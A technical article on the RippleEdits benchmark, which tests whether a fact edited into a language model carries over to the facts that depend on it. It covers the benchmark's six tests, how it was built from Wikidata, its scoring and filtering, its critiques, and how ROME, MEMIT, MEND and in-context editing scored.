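# RippleEdits: a test of whether knowledge edits carry over to the facts they entail

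## Ripple effects of an edit and the six tests for them

RippleEdits is a benchmark for language models that have had a single fact edited. It measures whether the edit carries over to facts that depend on the edited one and leaves other facts unchanged. Cohen, Biran and colleagues introduced it in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), which *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* published in 2024.

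Language models learn many facts in training. Some are wrong, others go out of date, and retraining a whole model to correct a few of them is expensive. Knowledge editing changes what a trained model says about a chosen fact without retraining it in full. Weight editing does this by altering the model's parameters. For example, in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained a second network to predict a weight update that would alter one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. In-context editing leaves the parameters as they are and states the new fact in the prompt.

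Researchers write a fact as a triple (e, r, o), with a subject entity e, a relation r and an object o, as in (Lionel Messi, Team, Inter Miami). An edit supplies a new object, o*. If o* replaces an object the model already held, the edit is a modification, (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*). If o* is added without replacing anything, the edit is an injection. An injection fills an empty slot when the relation allows only one object, such as a date of birth ((e, r, ∅) → (e, r, o*)), and extends a set when the relation allows several, such as siblings ((e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ}) → (e, r, {o₁, …, oₙ, o*})). The same edit can be a modification for one model and an injection for another, depending on what each model already held.

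### What the earlier tests checked

When RippleEdits appeared, researchers mostly tested editing on two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact. Both remain in use. *MetaKE* (2026) describes zsRE as widely used and evaluates a new editing method on both datasets.

zsRE (short for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) is a question-answering dataset. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced the weight-editing method ROME, used 10,000 of its records, each with a statement to edit, a paraphrase of that statement and one unrelated fact. The unrelated fact turned out to be a poor detector of damage. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, got 24.2% of the unrelated facts right. After edits by seven different methods the figure lay between 23.2% and 24.9%. A fact drawn at random from a very large pool seldom sits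 near the edit, where damage is most likely.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, which has 21,919 records, to be a harder test. Its edits are false statements to which the model assigns a low probability, such as one that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. It replaces the random unrelated fact with neighbourhood prompts, which are about other subjects that share the original object. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "The native language of Montesquieu is". After an edit that changes another French speaker's mother tongue to English, the model should still assign French a higher probability than English for this prompt. GPT-2 XL scored 78.1% on neighbourhood prompts before editing and between 5.5% and 75.4% afterwards, depending on the editing method. CounterFact also measures how fluently the edited model writes about the subject, and how closely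 that text resembles text about other subjects that have the new property.

Neither dataset has questions about other specific facts that should change because of the edit, so both can miss simple failures. Meng and colleagues themselves reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction. A model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle", so changing both takes two edits. A model can therefore pass every paraphrase check and still contradict itself when the question reverses the subject and object. Cohen and colleagues credit Hase and colleagues with examining earlier whether updates spread to entailed facts. The RippleEdits paper adds a general definition of the idea and a set of tests for it.

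### The ripple effect and its severity

When Messi changes teams, his league and country of residence may change too. Let K = {(eᵢ, rᵢ, oᵢ)}, for i from 1 to N, be a knowledge graph, a set of triples representing everything the model holds. Let δ be an edit, (e, r, o) → (e, r, o*). The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add to K, change in K or delete from K so that K matches the world as it would be after the edit. The edit's severity is |R(δ)|, the number of triples in that set.

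Edits vary widely in severity. An edit that puts Rome in France instead of Italy also affects which country the Colosseum is in, the language people speak in Rome, and many other facts. An edit that gives the musician Prince another sibling affects only a few facts about his family. Cohen and colleagues expect edits to popular subjects, which appear often in training text, to be generally more severe.

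The definition is clear, but applying it takes judgement. Cohen and colleagues count the language Romans speak among the facts that should change if an edit moves Rome to France, yet a city can pass to another country and keep its language. We can answer such questions by checking the real world when the new fact is true, but when it is false, someone has to decide which imagined world the edit describes, and more drastic edits leave more to decide.

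### The six tests

R(δ) can be very large, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two hops of the edit's subject or object, where each hop follows one triple. They illustrate all six tests with one made-up edit, the injection (Prince, Sibling, Nicholas Carminowe). Four of the tests consist of propagation questions, whose answers should follow from the edit.

Logical Generalization tests the facts that follow from the edit because of the relation's logical properties. Sibling is symmetric, so (e, Sibling, o) holds exactly when (o, Sibling, e) does. After the edit, the model should name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe. Location is transitive, meaning that (e, Location, o) ∧ (o, Location, z) ⇒ (e, Location, z), so an edit that moves a building to a new city should also move it to that city's country. The test applies such rules to the subject e, the old object o and the new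 object o*.

Compositionality I combines the edited fact with a fact about the new object. Let (o, r′, z) and (o*, r′, z*) be facts about the old and new objects, and let r∘r′ be the compound relation that follows r and then r′. The edit should change (e, r∘r′, z) to (e, r∘r′, z*). If r is Sibling and r′ is Profession, the compound relation is "profession of the sibling", and the answers for Prince should now include Carminowe's profession.

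Compositionality II tests chains that end with the edited fact. Another subject e′ has e as its object, (e′, r′, e), so the edit should change (e′, r′∘r, o) to (e′, r′∘r, o*). For example, Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should now include Carminowe. The edit itself supplies the right answer, o*, whereas in Compositionality I the model has to retrieve the answer, z*, from what it already stores about the new object.

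Subject Aliasing is the least demanding test. If e′ is another name for e, the edit should also change (e′, r, o) to (e′, r, o*). For example, Carminowe should also be a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson.

Preservation and Relation Specificity consist of retention questions, whose answers the edit should not change. Preservation applies when a relation can have several objects. Every existing triple (e, r, o′) with o′ ≠ o* should remain, so Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sibling after the edit adds Carminowe as a sibling. Relation Specificity covers other facts about the same subject. A triple (e, r′, z) should stay the same whenever z does not depend on the object of the edited fact. In the example, Prince's mother should stay the same, which is an awkward choice because the rules that generate the benchmark's questions derive a person's mother from a sibling's.

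CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts check whether an edit has changed the same relation for other subjects, such as whether Montesquieu still speaks French. Relation Specificity complements them by checking the edited subject's other relations.

### What the tests leave out

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the six tests cover a small fraction of the possible ripple effects. They do not test consequences more than two hops from the edit. They make one edit at a time, although anyone updating a model would want to make many. They also omit paraphrases of the edit and questions about similar subjects because benchmarks such as CounterFact already include them, so a high score on RippleEdits does not show that an edit would pass those checks.

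RippleEdits does not test whether an edit changes distant facts, and this is its hardest omission to repair. Changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, but no question in RippleEdits would detect such a change. There are too many such facts to check, and Cohen and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to determine automatically which triples an edit should affect.

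*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from the same months, goes further on the first two points but tests only composition. Its questions chain two to four facts, with up to four edits in one chain. For example, if an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British Prime Minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change. The full dataset has 9,218 cases with invented edits and 1,868 with real ones. On a subset of 3,000 invented cases, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions before editing and 7.4% after edits by ROME.

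### Ripple effects as damage

Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the further changes, R(δ), that an edit should bring about in full. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use the same term for a harmful side effect, in which an edit shifts the model's parameters and so disturbs its memory of other facts. They write the facts that a model holds after editing as F′ = F + ΔF + R(ΔF), where F is the original set, ΔF the intended change and R(ΔF) the ripple effect, which they say editing methods should aim to eliminate completely.

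Wang and colleagues looked for damage well outside the two-hop limit. They took a graph of 30,319 triples, edited facts in GPT-2 XL and measured how the perplexity of the other triples changed. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model. After a single ROME edit at a random place in the graph, average perplexity fell by 1.19 for facts one hop away and rose by 6.33 for facts with no connection to the edit. Across editing methods, they found no consistent relation between damage and distance in the graph. Similarity between the model's internal representations of a fact and of the edited fact was a better guide to damage.

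They report severe consequences for 16.51% of unrelated facts even with the best existing method, and say that retraining the most affected facts reduced the effect by 54.75%. The 16.51% presumably depends on the number of edits and the threshold for "severe", since they also find that one edit markedly changes the perplexity of only a few triples. They also used only one small model. Still, if graph distance is a poor guide to damage, Preservation and Relation Specificity cover only a narrow part of the possible damage, since their questions all concern the edited subject.

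In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) study damage from unlearning, a different operation that aims to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon. For each concept c, they compute U(θ, c) − U(θ′, c), the drop in accuracy on c from the original model θ to the altered model θ′. They define the ripple effect as the average drop over all concepts at semantic distance x from the target, as a function of x.

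To get the distances, they started with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, and used a language model to extract 584 distinct topics from them. For each topic, they ranked the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and used each article's rank as its distance. For Influenza B virus, the first ten or so articles include Influenza A virus, herd immunity ranks somewhere between 250 and 500, and the articles past 500 include unrelated ones such as Berkeley DB and the British Library cyberattack. The language model then wrote 352,961 questions from the articles.

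Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell most at distance 1, by more than 25% relative to the original model for GradDiff and TAR. It recovered with distance, though some loss remained past rank 50. One method, ELM, produced nearly identical curves of accuracy against distance in four model families. The models did much worse on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on topics at distance 1, which suggests that the methods suppress particular questions more than the subject behind them.

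Crowd workers who compared pairs of articles agreed with the ranking 85–97% of the time when one article was in the top ten and the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The curve is therefore reliable across broad bands of ranks, but not from one rank to the next. It comes closer to covering the case of the Polish population than anything in RippleEdits does. However, RippleBench ranks articles by similarity rather than entailment. None of its questions has an answer that should change to a new one, and Rinberg and colleagues decline to say what shape the ideal curve would have.

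Papers now use the term in both senses. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) defines ripple effects as unintended changes and cites Cohen and colleagues for the term. *ChainEdit* (2025) separates harmful ripple effects from beneficial ones, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds separately. Its positive ripple rate is the share of dependent facts that take their correct new value after an edit. Its negative ripple rate is the share of facts that should have stayed the same but that the model had right before the edit and wrong after it. Across five weight-editing methods tested on GPT-J with RippleEdits, the positive rate averaged 62.53% and the negative rate 64.74%. One rate does not predict the other. AlphaEdit and GLAME had similar positive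 rates, 66.83% and 68.23%, but AlphaEdit's negative rate was 71.19% and GLAME's was 54.46%.

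## How the edits and questions are made from Wikidata and scored

Cohen and colleagues generated RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public knowledge base that stores facts as triples. They had to write a sentence template and logical rules by hand for each relation, so they limited the benchmark to 54 relations. A program then produced the edits and questions in four steps, which they illustrate with the triple (Bill Gates, Spouse, Melinda Gates).

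### From a triple to its questions

The first step collects true triples for the three subsets. For RECENT, Cohen and colleagues sampled triples that Wikidata's editors had modified in a 250-day window after July 2022. These triples stand in for facts too new for an out-of-date model to have learned, though some may be old facts that an editor recorded late. A newer model, trained on text from 2024, may already have learned many of the RECENT facts, so the edits would add little to its knowledge.

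For RANDOM, RippleEdits splits Wikidata's entities into ten groups by how many triples each has, a rough measure of popularity. It draws 200 entities from each group and takes one triple per entity, for a total of 2,000 triples, but the final subset has 1,000 edits. For POPULAR, the subject's Wikipedia page had to be among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. This requirement helps because models often lack facts about obscure subjects, and an edit can modify a fact only if the model already has one.

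The second step turns each triple into an edit. A RECENT triple is already the new fact, so it needs no change. For the other two subsets, the program finds a false object by sampling 100,000 triples with the same relation, pooling their objects and picking one that differs from the true object. This method replaces a person with a person and a city with a city, but it doesn't ensure that the new fact is plausible. For example, Gates's new spouse is Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina, an Italian noblewoman who lived centuries ago.

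The third step generates the questions. For each relation r, Cohen and colleagues compiled a set, D_r, of relations whose objects should change when the object of r changes for the same subject. For r = Mother, the set includes Sibling, Sister, Brother, Aunt and Uncle. Each relation r′ in D_r has a rule that gives its new object. The rule that leads from Sibling to Mother is (e, Sibling, e′) ∧ (e′, Mother, z′) ⇒ (e, Mother, z′).

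The program applies these rules to e, o and o* to get the Logical Generalization questions. For Relation Specificity, it takes the Wikidata triples whose subject is e and whose relation is one of the 54 but not in D_r. Compositionality I uses the triples whose subject is o*, and Compositionality II uses those whose object is e. Subject Aliasing uses the other names Wikidata lists for e, and Preservation uses the objects e already had for the edited relation.

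For the Gates edit, these rules give questions such as the following:

- Who is Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina's spouse? The answer should be Bill Gates, because Spouse is symmetric (Logical Generalization).
- Who is the father of Bill Gates's spouse? The answer should be her father (Compositionality I).
- Who is the spouse of Jennifer Gates's father? The answer should be Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina (Compositionality II).
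- Who is the spouse of William Henry Gates III? The answer should again be Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina (Subject Aliasing).
- Where was Bill Gates born? The answer should stay the same (Relation Specificity).

The edit replaces Gates's only spouse, so no Preservation question applies. All the questions test facts that should be true after the edit. None tests whether the model has stopped naming Melinda Gates as his spouse, even though Cohen and colleagues' definition of the ripple effect includes triples that the model should delete.

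The last step fills in the templates to turn the edits and questions into sentences. The edit becomes "The spouse of Bill Gates is Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina", and the model completes sentences such as "The spouse of the father of Jennifer Gates is". When a subject already has several objects for a relation, a single Preservation question asks for any of them except o*, such as an award the person received "which is not" the newly added one.

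### Size and quality of the dataset

The published statistics are as follows, with questions given as averages per edit:

| | RECENT | RANDOM | POPULAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| All questions | 26.8 | 18.8 | 25.6 |
| Logical Generalization | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Compositionality I | 11.7 | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Compositionality II | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Subject Aliasing | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
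| Preservation | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Relation Specificity | 5.1 | 3.7 | 7.8 |

The mix of questions depends on how much Wikidata records about the entities. The new objects in RECENT appear in 192.4 triples on average, compared with 46.4 in RANDOM and 39.5 in POPULAR. This probably explains why RECENT has so many Compositionality I questions. Preservation has the fewest questions, with at most one per edit, and about half the edits have none.

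The paper's abstract gives the size as 5,000 edits, but the edits in its table add up to 4,000. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025), a paper on an editing method trained to make edits spread, combines the three subsets and divides 4,686 edits into 3,686 for training, 500 for validation and 500 for testing. The public release is therefore probably larger than the dataset in the table. The question counts differ even more. The table implies about 98,000 questions, or 24.5 per edit, and *PropMEND* has 44,602, or 9.5 per edit, so the two papers evidently counted different sets of questions.

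The release also calls Preservation "Forgetfulness", as *ChainEdit* notes, and later papers often use that name. A high Forgetfulness score is good, since it means the model kept the older objects.

Cohen and colleagues checked the quality of 200 randomly chosen questions. They found that all were sound, meaning that the subject, relation and object had matching types, and that 98.5% were grammatical. A question about the capital of Hillary Clinton, for example, would not be sound. The ungrammatical questions contained names in languages other than English. The check did not cover whether the expected answer follows from the edit.

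### Scoring

The model generates up to 20 tokens for each question. The answer counts as correct if any of Wikidata's names for the target object appears in the text, and where several objects are valid, one match is enough. For each of the six tests, Cohen and colleagues average the results within each edit and then across edits:

Acc = (1/|E|) Σ_{δ∈E} (1/|Q(δ)|) Σ_{q∈Q(δ)} s(q)

Here E is the set of edits with at least one usable question for that test, Q(δ) is the set of those questions for edit δ, and s(q) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Within a test, every edit counts equally, however many questions it has. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the six test scores, so Preservation, with about half a question per edit, counts as much as Compositionality I, with up to 11.7.

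Under string matching, a model that lists several people passes if one of them is right, even if it also names the old spouse. A correct answer fails if Wikidata does not list its wording. Liu, Durrett and Choi therefore also had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each answer matched a valid one. Their version of string matching searches the question as well as the model's response, so any response to a question that contains its own answer counts as correct.

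### The filter

Before scoring, Cohen and colleagues remove failed edits, where the edited model does not give o* when asked for the edited fact. They also remove questions that depend on facts the model did not know before the edit. For example, if the edit makes Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina the spouse of Gates, they drop the question about the father of Gates's spouse for any model that could not name her father before the edit.

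For GPT-2 XL, the filter kept 29% of the RECENT questions, 33% of the RANDOM ones and 71% of the POPULAR ones. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it kept 55%, 74% and 94%. Between 801 and 989 of the 2,000 RECENT edits remained, depending on the model. With in-context editing, at most 20% of the edits in any subset were testable on GPT-2 and GPT-J, so Cohen and colleagues left those results out.

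Without the filter, a wrong answer could mean either that the edit did not carry over to the entailed fact or that the model never knew the other fact in the chain. But the filter depends on both the model and the editing method, so each combination is tested on a different set of questions. A method that succeeds only on easy edits is tested only on the consequences of those edits.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a clear case of this in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Weight edits to these models often failed when the new object was several tokens long, so Park and Jo changed the editing procedure. On 100 POPULAR edits, the change raised the number of successful edits from 18 to 58 in one model, LLaDA, and from 20 to 70 in another, Dream. But accuracy on Logical Generalization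 appeared to fall, from 0.33 to 0.14 in LLaDA and from 0.50 to 0.22 in Dream.

However, for the edits that succeeded both with and without the correction, accuracy was the same under both conditions, at 0.33 in LLaDA and 0.50 in Dream. The apparent fall came from the additional edits, which were generally harder. The shared sets contained only nine edits for LLaDA and eight for Dream, so they are weak evidence that the correction is harmless, but they show how misleading the filtered scores can be. Park and Jo warn against comparing the scores directly, which were based on between 18 and 99 edits depending on the condition.

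Liu, Durrett and Choi dropped the filter so that every method would be tested on the same questions. They found that many questions concern obscure entities about which the model lacks the necessary facts, which is the problem the filter was meant to solve, so they built a second dataset around well-known entities. A fairer comparison on RippleEdits itself would use only the edits and questions that pass the filter for every method, but few might remain, as Park and Jo's shared sets suggest.

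### Whether the rules give the right answers

The example in which Prince's mother stays the same conflicts with the rule that leads from Sibling to Mother. That rule puts Mother in D_r for r = Sibling, so the program could not produce a Relation Specificity question about Prince's mother. The rule is also false for half-siblings who share only a father.

*ChainEdit* has a similar example with fathers. Suppose an edit makes B a sibling of A, and a rule says that siblings have the same father. Either A's father changes to B's, as if B's father had adopted A, or B's father changes to A's. Both updates satisfy the rule, but they cannot both be right, and the edit gives no reason to prefer either. A benchmark that accepts only one answer will mark a model wrong for choosing the other. *ChainEdit* writes both updates into its rules and leaves the choice to the user.

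Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue in *EVEDIT* that the problem affects any edit consisting of a single triple. Let K be what the model believes before an edit E. To work out the consequences of E, we need to choose some part of K to keep fixed, which they call the deduction anchor, A. Everything that follows logically from A and E is the editing boundary, and the model should give up any belief that contradicts it. Different anchors lead to different consequences. If an edit places one city near another city in a different country, we can keep the second city's country fixed and change the first city's, or do the reverse.

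They identify two common assumptions about the anchor. One is that it is empty, so nothing follows from the edit except paraphrases. The other, which they attribute to Cohen and colleagues, is that it contains everything in K that does not directly conflict with the edit. They prove that neither assumption works for a false edit that contradicts some but not all of the model's knowledge. What remains is inconsistent, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

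The attribution is not quite fair, because D_r lists some relations as ones that may change, and Relation Specificity requires only the others to stay the same. But Cohen and colleagues made that division by hand, and the edit does not determine it. This problem mostly affects the false edits in RANDOM and POPULAR.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested the effect on models by prompting them with false statements that one city is near another and asking which country the first city is in. The probability of the model's preferred answer fell, and the fall appeared to be larger in models that reason better. They propose replacing the bare triple with a description of an event that would make it true. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered related questions with more certainty when given such descriptions than when given the triple alone, though this doesn't show that its answers were right.

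Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, connect the issue to the old philosophical problem of how a rational agent should revise its beliefs. If we learn that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, they could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability a model should give to each possibility. Simple edits raise the same question. If the British Prime Minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, there is little reason to prefer any one of the many other places they could live. Edits also usually lack the source and surrounding conversation that people would use to interpret a surprising claim.

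Many consequences are also only probable. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change our estimate of whether it is venomous, but experts could reasonably disagree about how much. The rules in RippleEdits cannot represent these probable consequences, because each rule gives an answer that is either right or wrong.

Hase and colleagues propose a more controlled test. They take entities and relations from Wikidata but define the dependencies between facts themselves. For example, studying at a school of architecture makes a person likely, but not certain, to be an architect. They train a language model from scratch on sentences about this artificial world and fit a Bayesian model to the same data. After an edit, they compare the language model's probability for each related fact with the exact probability from the Bayesian model. The correct probabilities are therefore known,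 but only for an artificial world with ten relations and a language model built for the test.

### Dependence on Wikidata's other facts

Even when the rule is sound, the expected answer can depend on a Wikidata fact that the model does not have. *ChainEdit* gives the example of an edit to record that someone graduated from a certain university. If Wikidata and the model have different cities for the university, the model's answer can follow correctly from its own information and still be marked wrong. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata can be incomplete or out of date. Their filter should remove many such questions, so the objection matters most for studies that omit it.

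*ChainEdit* tests the objection with three variants of the POPULAR subset. The filtered variant keeps only questions whose intermediate facts the model gets right. The replaced variant replaces Wikidata's intermediate facts with the model's own and changes the expected answers to match. The in-prompt variant states the intermediate facts in the question. The results below, in percent, are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first two score columns are for MEMIT-Merge, a weight-editing method, used alone. The last is for MEMIT-Merge combined with ChainEdit, which uses logical rules to derive entailed facts and edits those in too.

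| Variant | Logical Generalization | Compositionality I and II | Logical Generalization with ChainEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.3 | 33.2 | 61.5 |
| Filtered | 19.5 | 34.6 | 71.0 |
| Replaced | 19.6 | 30.7 | 65.8 |
| In-prompt | 33.1 | 68.4 | 67.6 |

For MEMIT-Merge alone, removing or replacing the mismatched facts makes almost no difference, so disagreement with Wikidata does not explain its low scores. The disagreement matters more when a method does carry edits over to related facts. The original questions understate ChainEdit's Logical Generalization score by up to 9.5 points. Stating the intermediate fact in the prompt doubles the composition score, which suggests that the model is much better at combining an edited fact with one it has just read than with one it has stored. The score also jumped for a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from 24.1% to 64.4%.

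### Answers that the edit already contains

Subject Aliasing and Compositionality II questions require very little propagation, because the correct answer to both is o* itself, which appears word for word in the edited fact. A model that has learned to produce "Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina" whenever a question mentions a spouse and the Gates family could pass both tests without combining any facts.

Liu, Durrett and Choi found that 1,373 of the 2,959 propagation questions in their test set, or 46%, are these verbatim questions. The share is 100% for Subject Aliasing and Compositionality II, 55.2% for Logical Generalization and 11.7% for Compositionality I. Logical Generalization's share is high partly because of symmetric relations, where the answer is the subject of the edit.

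The distinction has a large effect on scores. When Liu, Durrett and Choi simply continued training all the parameters of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the edited sentence, its accuracy rose from 11.6% to 76.0% on verbatim propagation questions but fell from 9.2% to 7.8% on the others. Averaging the two groups would have suggested substantial propagation.

Preservation has a related problem. Its questions are supposed to ask about the other objects, but in the same test set, 81.9% of them have a valid answer that appears in the edited fact. In *PropMEND*'s version of the Prince example, the valid answers to the Preservation question include Nicholas Carminowe, the sibling that the edit added. If the released answer lists work the same way, a model can pass most Preservation questions by repeating the edit, even if it can no longer name Tyka Nelson.

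## How ROME, MEMIT, MEND and in-context editing scored

In-context editing, a baseline that only states the new fact in the prompt, did best on RippleEdits. Cohen and colleagues also tested three weight-editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND. In-context editing scored higher than ROME in five of the six cases where both were run on the same model and subset.

### How each method makes an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) grew out of an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* on where a model stores facts. Each transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the information at each token. The experimenters ran GPT-2 XL on a factual prompt, then ran it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the model usually no longer gave the correct answer. In a third run, they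 kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run, and measured how much of the correct answer's lost probability this recovered.

Across 1,000 facts, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the model's probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for the MLPs and 1.6 for attention, so ROME edits the MLP of one middle layer.

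ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value v = Wk is a vector that encodes information about the subject. To make an edit, ROME first computes the subject's key, k\*, by averaging over short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model produce the new object, o\*. The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a", so that the model still represents the subject as the same kind of thing.

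The last step changes W so that k\* maps to v\* and other keys keep their values as nearly as possible. If the columns of K are the existing keys and those of V their values, ROME minimises ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*. The solution is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C = KKᵀ describes how keys are distributed, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk, which is small unless k is similar to k\*, as measured by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k. The weight change Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ has rank one because it is the product of a column vector and a row vector.

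MEMIT extends this to many edits at once. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced ROME's exact constraint with a least-squares compromise between old and new facts. With the new keys and values in matrices K₁ and V₁, the change to a layer is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ is an estimate of C multiplied by a weight that sets how strongly to protect old facts. MEMIT also spreads the edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It works out what the subject's internal state should be at the last of these layers, then goes through them in order. The first layer covers a sixth of the gap, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on. After 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, MEMIT had 96.7% of the edited facts right and ROME 21.0%. RippleEdits makes one edit at a time, so it gives MEMIT no credit for this.

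*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND, which trains small networks to turn the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one example into a better-targeted edit. The gradient for a d × d weight matrix has d² entries, too many for a network to process efficiently. But for a single token the gradient equals guᵀ, where u is the layer's input and g is the gradient at its output, so the network needs only the 2d numbers in u and g. It returns adjusted vectors ũ and g̃, and the edit is W̃ = W − αg̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size.

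The networks are trained to make the edited model give the new answer to a rephrased question and keep its predictions for an unrelated question the same. Neither objective rewards getting entailed facts right.

The in-context baseline puts a sentence of the form "Imagine that … would have been …" before each question. For the Gates edit, the sentence would be "Imagine that Ricciarda Cybo Malaspina would have been the spouse of Bill Gates". Cohen and colleagues chose "Imagine that" because a false edit can contradict what the model already knows.

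### The 2023 results

Cohen and colleagues ran ROME on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), GPT-J (6 billion), LLaMA (7 billion) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They ran MEMIT only on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and MEND only on GPT-2 XL. They tested in-context editing on LLaMA, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3 (175 billion). Outsiders could not edit GPT-3's weights. All these models are now old, and the scores are mainly of historical interest.

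Averaged over the three subsets, in-context editing beat ROME by 29 points on LLaMA and by about 12 on GPT-NeoX. The results for LLaMA on POPULAR, in percent, are typical of the larger gap:

| Test | ROME | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|
| Logical Generalization | 22.0 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 37.4 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 16.2 | 67.6 |
| Subject Aliasing | 100 | 100 |
| Preservation | 100 | 100 |
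| Relation Specificity | 20.6 | 78.0 |
| Mean of all six | 49.4 | 81.3 |
| Mean without Subject Aliasing and Preservation | 24.1 | 72.0 |

Perfect scores on Subject Aliasing and Preservation contribute 33.3 points of ROME's 49.4 average. Subject Aliasing is a weak test after filtering, since every remaining edit already makes the model answer o\* under the subject's usual name. Preservation has the fewest questions but counts for a sixth of the average. Without these two tests, ROME's average falls by half, to about 24, while in-context editing's falls only to about 72.

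Relation Specificity is perhaps ROME's worst result. Because of the filter, a score of 20.6% means that ROME lost nearly four in five known facts about the subject that were unrelated to the edit. It did about as badly on POPULAR with GPT-2 XL (18.5%) and GPT-J (22.3%), and better with GPT-NeoX (50.8%). In-context editing also disturbed about a fifth of these facts on LLaMA, but only while the sentence was in the prompt.

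For LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, Cohen and colleagues report how many edits and questions survived the filter under weight editing, but not under in-context editing. Differences in the questions could therefore explain some of the gap between the two approaches, though probably not all 29 points.

### Exceptions and patterns

ROME beat in-context editing overall only on RECENT with GPT-NeoX, by 71.4 to 69.9. Its lead came from the composition tests, where it scored 54.3 on Compositionality I and in-context editing scored 29.0. That low score is odd because in-context editing scored 90.0 and 92.4 on the same test with the same model in the other two subsets. ROME was also slightly ahead on Compositionality II with GPT-NeoX in all three subsets.

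MEND scored highest on Logical Generalization with GPT-2 XL, averaging 39.1% across the subsets, compared with 29.0% for MEMIT and 26.5% for ROME. But it scored only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two composition tests, where ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 39%. Cohen and colleagues suggest that different methods may capture different kinds of ripple effect. They may be right, but the evidence comes from one small model.

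The choice of subset can matter more than the choice of method. On GPT-J, ROME's Logical Generalization score was 53.8% on RANDOM and 5.5% on POPULAR. Cohen and colleagues think the severity of the edits could explain this, since more facts depend on a fact about a popular subject. This explanation is less convincing given that ROME scored only 15.2% on RECENT, whose subjects average about 190 Wikipedia page views a day, compared with about 7,400 for those in POPULAR. The subsets also differ in the relations they contain, and some rules may be harder than others.

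Preservation scores also varied between datasets. Weight-editing methods scored between 9.9% and 30.8% on RANDOM, but at least 97.6% on both RECENT and POPULAR. Cohen and colleagues take the difference between RANDOM and POPULAR as a sign that models retain knowledge about popular subjects more easily. This explanation does not fit the high scores on RECENT, whose subjects are mostly obscure. The scores may also be based on few questions, since there was only about half a Preservation question per edit before filtering.

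ROME's average score over all tests and subsets rose with model size, from 50.6 for GPT-2 XL to 51.6 for GPT-J, 53.0 for LLaMA and 63.1 for GPT-NeoX. Most of the rise is between LLaMA and GPT-NeoX, which come from different developers and differ in other ways, so it may not be due to size alone. Only the three sizes of GPT-2 that Cohen and colleagues tested, from 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters, allow a comparison within one family. With in-context editing, GPT-3 averaged 83.6, only slightly more than LLaMA's 82.2, although GPT-3 has 25 times as many parameters.

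### What the wrong answers looked like

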